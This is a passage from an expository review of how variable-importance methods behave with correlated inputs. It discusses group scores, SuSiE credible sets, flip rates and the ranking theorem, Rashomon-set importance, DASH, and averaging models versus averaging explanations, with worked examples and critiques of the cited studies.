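If near-copies end up in different groups, removing one group at a time fails as it does for single inputs. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten inputs each. The second group was a near-copy of the first, and the third was independent of both. The target was twice the signal behind the first group, plus the signal behind the third and a little noise. The table shows their results for a support vector machine, a flexible non-linear model.

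| Group | Shuffled together | Left out and refitted | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second, near-copy of the first | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Leaving out either of the first two groups does not worsen prediction, although their shared signal accounts for most of the variation in the target. Au and colleagues therefore also add groups one at a time, always choosing the one that improves prediction most. Over 100 random subsamples, this procedure chose the first group first 46 times and the second group first 54 times, and it always added the third group next. The group left over, a near-copy of the one chosen first, improved prediction by more than a very low threshold in only 15 subsamples. This pattern shows that the first two groups are interchangeable, which their separate scores do not reveal.

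Large groups can outscore small ones because they contain more inputs. Some researchers divide each score by the size of the group, but Au and colleagues dispute this. In their example, one group has six inputs, two of which affect the target, and another has two inputs, one of which affects the target as strongly as either of those. The larger group is about twice as important, but dividing by size gives it 2/6 and the smaller group 1/2, which reverses the order. The divided score also falls when a group gains an input that doesn't affect the target. Dividing by size makes sense if every input costs money, but not as a way to measure how much information a group contains.

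A group's importance also depends on how strongly its inputs are correlated. In another simulation, three groups affected the target through the same formula, but their inputs were correlated to different degrees. When importance was measured by shuffling in a random forest, the most loosely correlated group scored less than half as much as the most tightly correlated one. The forest's first splits more often used inputs from the tightly correlated group, even inputs with no effect. Part of such a difference can be real, because groups with equal coefficients can differ in importance. Two inputs with coefficients of 0.5 each explain 0.95 of the target's variance at a correlation of 0.9, but only 0.5 if they are uncorrelated.

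Grouping may also disguise the contribution of a single input, as Jullum and colleagues warn. In their car insurance example, the "personal information" group contains 13 inputs, including gender, income and distance to work. If gender raised a customer's predicted risk by 5 percentage points and income lowered it by 5, the two would cancel in the group's score. A company could choose its groups to conceal its use of gender, so an auditor should also score sensitive inputs individually.

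### Letting the data decide how fine the answer is

Some methods report a single input when the data can distinguish it from the others, and a group when the data cannot. Hierarchical testing does this with a tree of groups. It first tests whether the largest group adds anything to the prediction. If that group does, the method tests the smaller groups within it, and continues down each branch until a test fails.

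With 100 cases from the running example, the pair easily passes the test. At a correlation of 0.9, the coefficient of X1 is typically about four times its standard error, so the method can go on to report X1 alone. At 0.99, the coefficient is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the method usually stops at the pair.

Hierarchical testing requires the analyst to arrange the inputs in a tree of nested groups in advance, and the inputs may not fit one. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method can considerably overstate the uncertainty about which inputs matter.

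Group knockoffs apply the knockoff method to whole groups. The artificial copies need to preserve the joint distribution only when the analyst swaps an entire group with its copy, so the copies can differ more from the originals. If X1 and X2 in the running example form one group, the copy of X1 no longer needs a correlation of at least 0.8 with the original. The copied pair can be independent of the original pair, which makes a real effect much easier to detect. But the result applies only to the group as a whole, and the analyst must choose the groups beforehand.

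### Credible sets

Wang and colleagues developed SuSiE (sum of single effects), a method that does not require groups to be defined in advance. They designed it for genetics, where researchers look for the DNA variants that affect a trait. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so many pairs of variants have correlations above 0.99, and some are identical in the data.

The method reports credible sets. A 95 per cent credible set is a set of inputs with at least a 95 per cent probability of containing an input whose coefficient is not zero. The simplest version assumes that exactly one input has an effect:

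1. Give every input the same prior probability of being the one.
2. Regress the target on each input separately, and use the fit to update the probabilities.
3. Sort the inputs from most to least probable, and add them to the set until their total probability reaches 95 per cent.

Suppose two variants are identical in every person and one of them affects the trait. The regressions on each variant fit equally well, so with enough data each variant gets a probability of 0.5. Neither reaches 95 per cent alone, so the set contains both. We can conclude that one of the two variants has an effect, but not which one.

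For near-copies, the answer depends on the amount of data. In the running example, X1 alone explains 1 unit of variance and X2 alone explains ρ². With n cases, a known noise variance and little prior information about the size of the effect, the probabilities have a ratio of about

P(X1) / P(X2) = exp( n(1 − ρ²) / 2 )

The table assumes a sample whose covariances equal their true values.

| Correlation | Cases | Probability of X1 | Probability of X2 | 95% credible set |
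|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | X1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 73% | 27% | X1 and X2 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 98% | 2% | X1 |
| Exact copies | any number | 50% | 50% | X1 and X2 |

Chance affects these probabilities in real samples, which makes the ranking within the credible set much less reliable than the set itself. With 100 cases at a correlation of 0.99, the idle input gets the higher probability in about 24 per cent of samples, as often as it gets the larger least-squares coefficient. The set leaves out X1 in fewer than 1 per cent of samples.

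SuSiE allows for several effects by adding up these single-effect models. For each effect, it subtracts the current estimates of the others from the target and fits a single-effect model to what remains. It cycles through the effects until the estimates settle. Each effect can then produce its own credible set.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two pairs of identical variants, where one variant in each pair has an effect. Each of the four variants has a probability of about 0.5 of having an effect. These probabilities alone don't rule out both effects coming from the same pair, but the two credible sets show that each pair contains one effect. By contrast, the elastic net selects all four variants, and methods that limit false discoveries among single inputs select none.

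Individual probabilities become even less useful as groups grow. Twenty identical variants would each get a probability of 0.05, so an analyst who kept only inputs with high individual probabilities would discard them all. *Prescreen, Then Subsample* (2026) considers SuSiE as a first step in reducing large biomedical datasets and notes that high correlation can lower individual probabilities like this. *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model* (2025) extends SuSiE to outcomes measured as the time until an event and applies it to genetic regions linked to asthma.

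The 95 per cent probability depends on the model's assumptions. If researchers did not record the variant that affects the trait, a set may contain only variants closely correlated with it. If two near-copies both have effects, the set does contain at least one input with an effect, but a reader may wrongly conclude that it contains only one. An input that appears in no set may still have an effect too small to detect.

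The method can also produce sets of unrelated inputs when it looks for more effects than the data support. According to *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming* (2022), the original software therefore reports a set only if every pair of inputs in it has a correlation above 0.5. This cutoff is a rule of thumb and is not part of the probability calculation.

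### Evidence from neural networks

Krell and colleagues tested whether grouping helps with neural networks that take maps as input. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells. They started with real correlations between places and strengthened them in steps. Each cell contributed to the target through its own function, so they knew every cell's correct contribution. They trained 360 networks, ten for each combination of nine levels of correlation and four sample sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

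For each network, they compared the SHAP values of the cells with the correct contributions. Stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement, but it made the agreement vary much more. With a million training cases, most of this variation disappeared. Tests of whether the SHAP values matched each network's own behaviour gave similar results at all levels of correlation. Krell and colleagues conclude that the explanations varied mainly because the networks had learned to use different cells.

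They then scored square blocks of cells in four of the ten networks. Moving from single cells to two-by-two blocks substantially improved agreement with the correct contributions, and the improvement tended to be larger when the correlation was stronger. Much of the disagreement had therefore been about which of several neighbouring cells deserved the credit, which a block score does not settle.

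Scoring the blocks directly gave almost the same results as adding up the scores of their cells. Krell and colleagues take this as evidence that correlation did not make SHAP inaccurate. But they used marginal SHAP, and the target was a sum of functions that each depend on one cell. For such a function, the two methods give exactly the same scores at any level of correlation, so the comparison was not a strong test.

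The two methods can disagree for models with a more complex structure. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, an earlier paper led by Krell, examined FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog from three-dimensional weather data. The explanations changed greatly with the grouping, and Krell and colleagues later wrote that different scales could give opposite descriptions of the model. The earlier paper recommends comparing several groupings because each one tests a different aspect of the model. For example, if a block of cells matters but no single cell does when scored alone, the network may be responding to a pattern across the block or using the cells as substitutes for one another.

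## How unstable are importance rankings, and does averaging over models help?

When correlated inputs can replace one another, two training runs can produce models that predict equally well but rank the inputs differently. The flip rate measures how often this happens. It is the share of pairs of retrained models that rank two given inputs in opposite orders. If a share p of the models puts the second input first, two models picked at random disagree with probability

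flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

The rate is 0 when all models agree and reaches its maximum of 50 per cent when they are evenly divided.

In the running example at a correlation of 0.99, least squares gives the idle input the larger coefficient in 24 per cent of samples of 100 cases. The flip rate between two such samples is therefore 2 × 0.24 × 0.76, or 36 per cent. The flip rate falls to about 2.5 per cent with 1,000 cases, or with 100 cases at a correlation of 0.9.

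### The ranking theorem

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of inputs can have all of the following properties if two models disagree about a pair:

- Faithful: if a model scores one input above another, the ranking puts that input first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides the order of every pair.

To prove this, suppose one model scores input A above input B, and another scores B above A. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking must then rank A above B for the second model too. But the second model scores B higher, so a faithful ranking must rank B above A for that model, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking puts B above A.

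The theorem depends almost entirely on the premise that two models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. The proof doesn't use correlation, SHAP or even the models' accuracy. It needs only one model that reverses the order, so the theorem applies equally to a pair whose order flips in half of all retrainings and to a pair whose order flips once in a million. If inaccurate models count, the premise is true of almost any two inputs.

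The theorem is therefore informative only if the disagreeing models are both good. In the running example, a linear model with at least as much weight on X2 as on X1 has an added error of at least ½(1 − ρ), which is 5 per cent of the best error at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.5 per cent at 0.99. If "good" means within 1 per cent of the best error, every good linear model gives X1 the larger coefficient at a correlation of 0.9, but some do not at 0.99.

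The premise is easiest to satisfy when two inputs have interchangeable roles, as in Y = ½X1 + ½X2 + noise. Swapping the inputs in any model that ranks X1 above X2 gives a model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure favors neither input, each ranking is equally likely over repeated samples, so any fixed ranking does not match half of the models.

Caraker and colleagues go further and call the premise inescapable for ordinary random training procedures at any positive correlation. Their argument doesn't support this, because they assume that each input is equally likely to score higher, which need not be true when one input matters more. In their own experiments with boosted trees, flips disappeared when the two true coefficients differed enough. At a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 was enough. At 0.9, the flip rate was still 40 per cent with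 a difference of 0.5, and reached zero with a difference of 1. The exact thresholds are uncertain, because a second experiment at 0.9 found no flips at a difference of 0.2, where the first had found 48 per cent.

### Flip rates in trained models

Caraker and colleagues also measured flip rates on a standard breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They trained 50 XGBoost models and ranked the inputs in each by average absolute SHAP value. The table shows five pairs of inputs. "Worst" means the largest values found in a sample.

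| Pair of inputs | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter, worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity, mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius, worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius, mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area, mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Two features swap ranks often only when they carry overlapping information and have similar average importance scores. The most strongly correlated pairs are not the ones that flip most. Worst perimeter and worst area have nearly equal average scores, 0.94 and 0.90, so small changes in training can reverse their order. Mean area and mean concave points are also strongly correlated, but their scores differ enough that their order rarely changes.

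The result for Lending Club loans fits this explanation. In a version of the data with 32,581 loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. The borrower's age and length of credit history, for example, had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions.

The measured instability also depends on what changes between runs. In the main breast cancer experiment, each model had its own split into training and test cases, and 37 per cent of all 435 pairs had a flip rate above 10 per cent. With one fixed split, so that only the random choices during training differed, 23 per cent did. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test sets. But fixing the split also gave every model the same training cases, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of changing the test cases from that of changing the training cases.

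Flips require some random element. With the random sampling of rows and columns turned off, XGBoost produced the same model whatever the seed. Training each model on a different 80 per cent of the rows, with that sampling still off, made 45 pairs unstable.

The share of unstable pairs also depends on the type of model and the importance score. With neural networks, 87 per cent of pairs were unstable. The random sampling used to estimate SHAP values could have caused some of this, so the researchers repeated the estimate 20 times for a single network and found only 11 per cent of pairs unstable. In another comparison on boosted trees, 91 per cent of pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41 per cent under SHAP.

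### How common is instability?

Caraker and colleagues then surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds and examined every pair of inputs with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10 per cent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two inputs differently from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable.

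The 68 per cent figure is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair of inputs, not the share of importance rankings that are unreliable. A dataset counts as unstable even if both inputs in that pair are near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs, so they are more likely to be classified as unstable. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 inputs, 35 per cent were unstable, compared with 93 per cent of those with 20 or more.

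Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true rate of disagreement is just above the threshold. But the survey can also count a pair whose true rate is below the threshold. If only 5 per cent of all possible retrained models would rank a pair in the less common order, the chance of seeing three or more such models among 20 is about 7.5 per cent. With 20 such pairs, if they were independent, the chance that at least one would cross the threshold is 79 per cent. The survey is good evidence that some instability is common in tables with many inputs, but it doesn't give a reliable lower bound.

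### The Bank of England staff simulation

Flip rates compare models with one another. In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England instead compared importance rankings with a known equation. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the target was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The inputs were independent in one version and correlated in the other, where most correlations were weak (the median absolute value was about 0.20) but some were much stronger.

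They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a neural network, and ranked the inputs using SHAP, permutation importance, LIME and partial dependence plots. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around one case, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes. They repeated this 500 times and measured how well each ranking of the top ten inputs agreed with the ranking by true coefficients.

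With independent inputs, the rank correlations were close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median correlations were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative correlations. In many runs, one of the three inputs with the largest true coefficients dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino give this one range for all four models, but in theory linear regression should do much better. In a correct linear model with standardised inputs, an input with coefficient b has a permutation importance of 2b², an average absolute marginal SHAP value proportional to |b|, and a partial dependence plot that is a line with slope b. LIME should also give a value close to b, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere. All four methods should therefore rank the inputs by the size of their coefficients, however correlated the inputs are.

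Only errors in the estimated coefficients could disturb that order, and with 50,000 rows these should be small. Even with a variance inflation factor of 10 and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is √(10/50,000), or 0.014. If the rankings for linear regression also fell well below perfect agreement, the cause would have to be something other than how the scoring methods respond to correlation, such as nearly equal true coefficients, very large noise, or inputs with unequal variances.

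The choice of benchmark matters more for the flexible models. A forest trained on correlated inputs may use a stand-in for the input in the equation. A score that credits the stand-in then describes the forest correctly but is counted as a mistake in the simulation. The results are a reason not to read a model's importance scores as the coefficients of the process behind the data, but they do not show how often the scores misdescribe the model. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related inputs and testing how predictions respond to planned changes in the inputs.

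### Reporting the range over good models

One response to the ranking theorem is to stop reporting a single score. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici propose model class reliance, which is the lowest and highest importance that an input has in any good model. For the running example, take all linear models within 1 per cent of the best error and score them by permutation importance:

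| Correlation | Range for X1 | Range for X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.24 to 2.94 | about 0 to 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 to 5.80 | about 0 to 0.99 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the importance ranges don't overlap, so every good model relies more on X1. At 0.99 they overlap, and the importance ranking depends on the model.

Two separate ranges leave out how the scores vary together. The importance clouds of Dong and Rudin keep this information by plotting each good model as a point, with one axis for each input. Four points from the cloud at a correlation of 0.99 are:

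| Coefficients | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1.7, −0.7 | 5.76 | 0.97 |

The cloud has no point where X1 scores 0.18 and X2 scores 0, because a good model that makes little use of one input must rely on the other. The ranges alone would not rule out that combination.

An analyst who wants a ranking can keep only the comparisons that hold in all good models. The result is a partial order, which is stable and faithful but leaves some pairs unranked. Caraker and colleagues credit Laberge and others (2023) with observing that rankings across good models are inherently partial. Suppose the running example has a third, independent input with a coefficient of 0.5, which scores 0.5 in the best model. At a correlation of 0.99, no pair of inputs has the same order in all good models, so the partial order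 is empty. Yet every good model relies far more on X1 and X2 together, with a joint score of about 2, than on the third input. Group scores can thus show a difference that a partial order of single inputs misses.

### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The set of good models also changes with the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) resampled one dataset of 124 cases 500 times. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of a certain input ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, so some of them did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of them relied on it.

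Their method therefore averages over resamples as well as models:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original cases, with replacement.
2. Find all the good models for it.
3. Calculate the share of these models in which the input's importance is at most k.
4. Repeat many times and average the shares.

Doing this for every value of k gives a distribution of importance. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose an input has zero importance in 4 of 10 good models in one resample and in 1,000 of 10,000 in another. The estimated probability of zero importance is then the average of 40 and 10 per cent, or 25 per cent.

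In four simulations, the method perfectly separated the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones, as did several simpler methods. Among these, only its intervals also reliably contained the importance calculated from the true equation on new data, doing so 95 per cent of the time. However, none of the simulations included near-copies, for which the theory is weakest. The theory assumes that if a model's error is close to that of the true process, its importance scores are too. This is false for exact copies, and at a correlation of 0.99, a 1 per cent difference in error allows scores for X1 from 0.18 to 5.80.

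Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to HIV-infected cells to find genes that help predict how active the virus is. LINC00486, a gene that earlier work had not connected with HIV, ranked first, with a 78 per cent probability of positive importance. They describe this as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, but in 96 per cent of resamples the range of importance over good models included zero, so at least one good tree could do without it. The gene is still a promising candidate for laboratory work because most good trees use it.

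These methods need a list or a mathematical description of all good models, which exists for only a few model classes. With ten inputs and trees up to four levels deep, there can be more than 10¹² good trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that produces trees in order, starting with the best. It ran up to a hundred times faster than the previous method, and an analyst who stops it early still has the best trees.

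### DASH

For larger models, a practical alternative is to retrain many times and average the scores. DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), a version by Caraker and colleagues, trains 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings and limits each tree to between 10 and 50 per cent of the columns. It then keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, selects up to 30 that differ most in how they use the inputs, and averages their SHAP values.

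The test of DASH used simulated data with 50 inputs in ten groups of five. Stability was the average rank correlation between importance rankings from repeated runs. At a correlation of 0.9 within groups, stability was 0.977 for DASH, 0.958 for the usual practice of explaining the best single model, and 0.938 for one very large model with as many trees as DASH. But retraining one model with 30 seeds and averaging the SHAP values also gave about 0.977. The gain in stability therefore comes from averaging over independently trained models rather than from DASH's selection steps.

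DASH also scored well on accuracy, but the researchers defined the correct importance as an equal share for each member of a group. As they acknowledge, the method spreads credit evenly by design, so this test favours it.

Averaging works slowly when two inputs have similar importance. Let Δ be the average gap between their scores over retrained models, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gaps are normally distributed, an average over M new models puts the two inputs in the wrong order with probability

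p = Φ(−Δ√M / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues estimate Δ/σ at about 0.15. The table compares their measured flip rates with the values of 2p(1 − p) that this ratio implies.

| Models averaged | Measured flip rate | Expected with new models each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 49% |
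| 2 | 47% | 49% |
| 5 | 44% | 47% |
| 10 | 45% | 43% |
| 25 | 30% | 35% |
| 50 | 0% | 25% |

The measured rate reaches zero at 50 because the researchers trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 contains the same models and must give the same answer. Even at 25, two random selections from the pool share about half their models, so their averages agree more often than independent ones would. The researchers' formula implies that reducing p to 5 per cent for this pair takes about 120 models. The researchers report in their summary that flip rates are below 1 per cent with 25 models, but this pair still flipped 30 per cent of the time, and a separate simulation had rates of 3 to 4 per cent.

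If two inputs have exactly equal average scores, averaging over more models never settles their order. The two averages move closer together, but chance still decides which is slightly ahead, so the flip rate stays at 50 per cent. The analyst has to declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest doing so when the average gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error. With enough models, however, this test will detect gaps too small to matter.

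### Averaging models or averaging scores?

An analyst with many models can score each one and average the scores, as DASH does, or average the models' predictions and score the combined model. The results can differ. Suppose X1 and X2 are exact copies and two models have the coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1). X1's permutation importance averages 1 over the two models, but it is 0.5 in the combined model, which has coefficients (0.5, 0.5).

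Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues argued in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (February 2026) for scoring the combined model when the aim is to learn about the data. Their argument is clearest for LOCO. The full model and the one trained without the input both have some extra error from imperfect training, and the difference between these extra errors distorts the score.

For X1 in the running example, the ideal errors are 1.19 without the input and 1 with it, so the true LOCO score is 0.19. Suppose that imperfect training adds 0.04 to the first error and 0.10 to the second. The score is then 1.23 − 1.10 = 0.13, and averaging many such scores still gives about 0.13. Averaging the predictions first reduces the extra errors themselves. If they come entirely from random variation between models, averaging B models whose outputs have correlation r multiplies them by

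r + (1 − r)/B

With ten models and r = 0.5, this factor is 0.55. The extra errors fall to 0.022 and 0.055, and the score rises to 0.157. Paillard and colleagues state this reduction as a general result for LOCO with squared error, but their proof also requires the full and reduced models to have equal systematic errors. Averaging doesn't remove these errors.

The experiments used neural networks and random forests on three simulated problems with 20 inputs. Scoring the combined model gave clearly more accurate results for LOCO and SAGE. SAGE uses the Shapley formula to divide the reduction in a model's error among its inputs. The gains were small for conditional and permutation importance. Those measures compare the same model's errors before and after a change to one input, so most of the extra error cancels.

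These simulations used correlations of only 0 or 0.3, so they do not test near-copies. The theory for permutation importance also requires every combination of input values to occur with at least a minimum density, a condition that fails under very strong correlation. In the example with exact copies, the two ways of averaging gave 1 and 0.5. LOCO scores for near-copies are close to zero even when estimated perfectly.

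Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people in the UK Biobank. A combination of ten boosted models explained 62 per cent of the variance, compared with an average of 54 per cent for single models. Two proteins related to insulin and body fat stood out in the combined model's LOCO scores, but their scores averaged over the single models were hard to distinguish from zero. Known biology makes the combined model's result plausible but cannot confirm the exact scores.

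Caraker and colleagues say their results challenge the advice to explain a single ensemble, but the ensemble they tested was one boosted model with 2,000 trees, not an average of independently trained models. For signed marginal SHAP values, explaining the average of several models gives the same result as averaging their separate explanations, provided all the models use the same background data and output scale. The two results can differ only if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging. An input with coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 in two models then keeps its importance, although its coefficient in the averaged model is zero.

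### What an average estimates

An average over retrained models describes what a training procedure tends to do with a certain kind of data. In the running example at a correlation of 0.99, averaging least-squares models over many fresh samples gives coefficients of 1 and 0. Averaging ridge models with the earlier penalty gives about 0.52 and 0.43. Both averages become stable with enough samples, but they give the idle input different coefficients.

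Retraining on the same data is a weaker check. Least squares returns the same coefficients every time, so its flip rate is zero, even in the 24 per cent of samples where the idle input ranks first. Changing the seed of a boosted model shows how much the ranking depends on random choices in training, but all the models are affected by the same chance patterns in the data. Resampling the cases gives some idea of the effect of those patterns, but the resamples are still centred on the original dataset.

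A stable average importance also does not show that an input causes the target, because every good model may rely on an input that is only an effect of the target.

An average over models can also fail to explain a decision made by one of them. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 per cent of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used. Averaging the SHAP values gave each applicant one consistent main reason. But if the lender's model rejected someone mainly because of a low bonus, an average that ranks salary first does not explain that decision.
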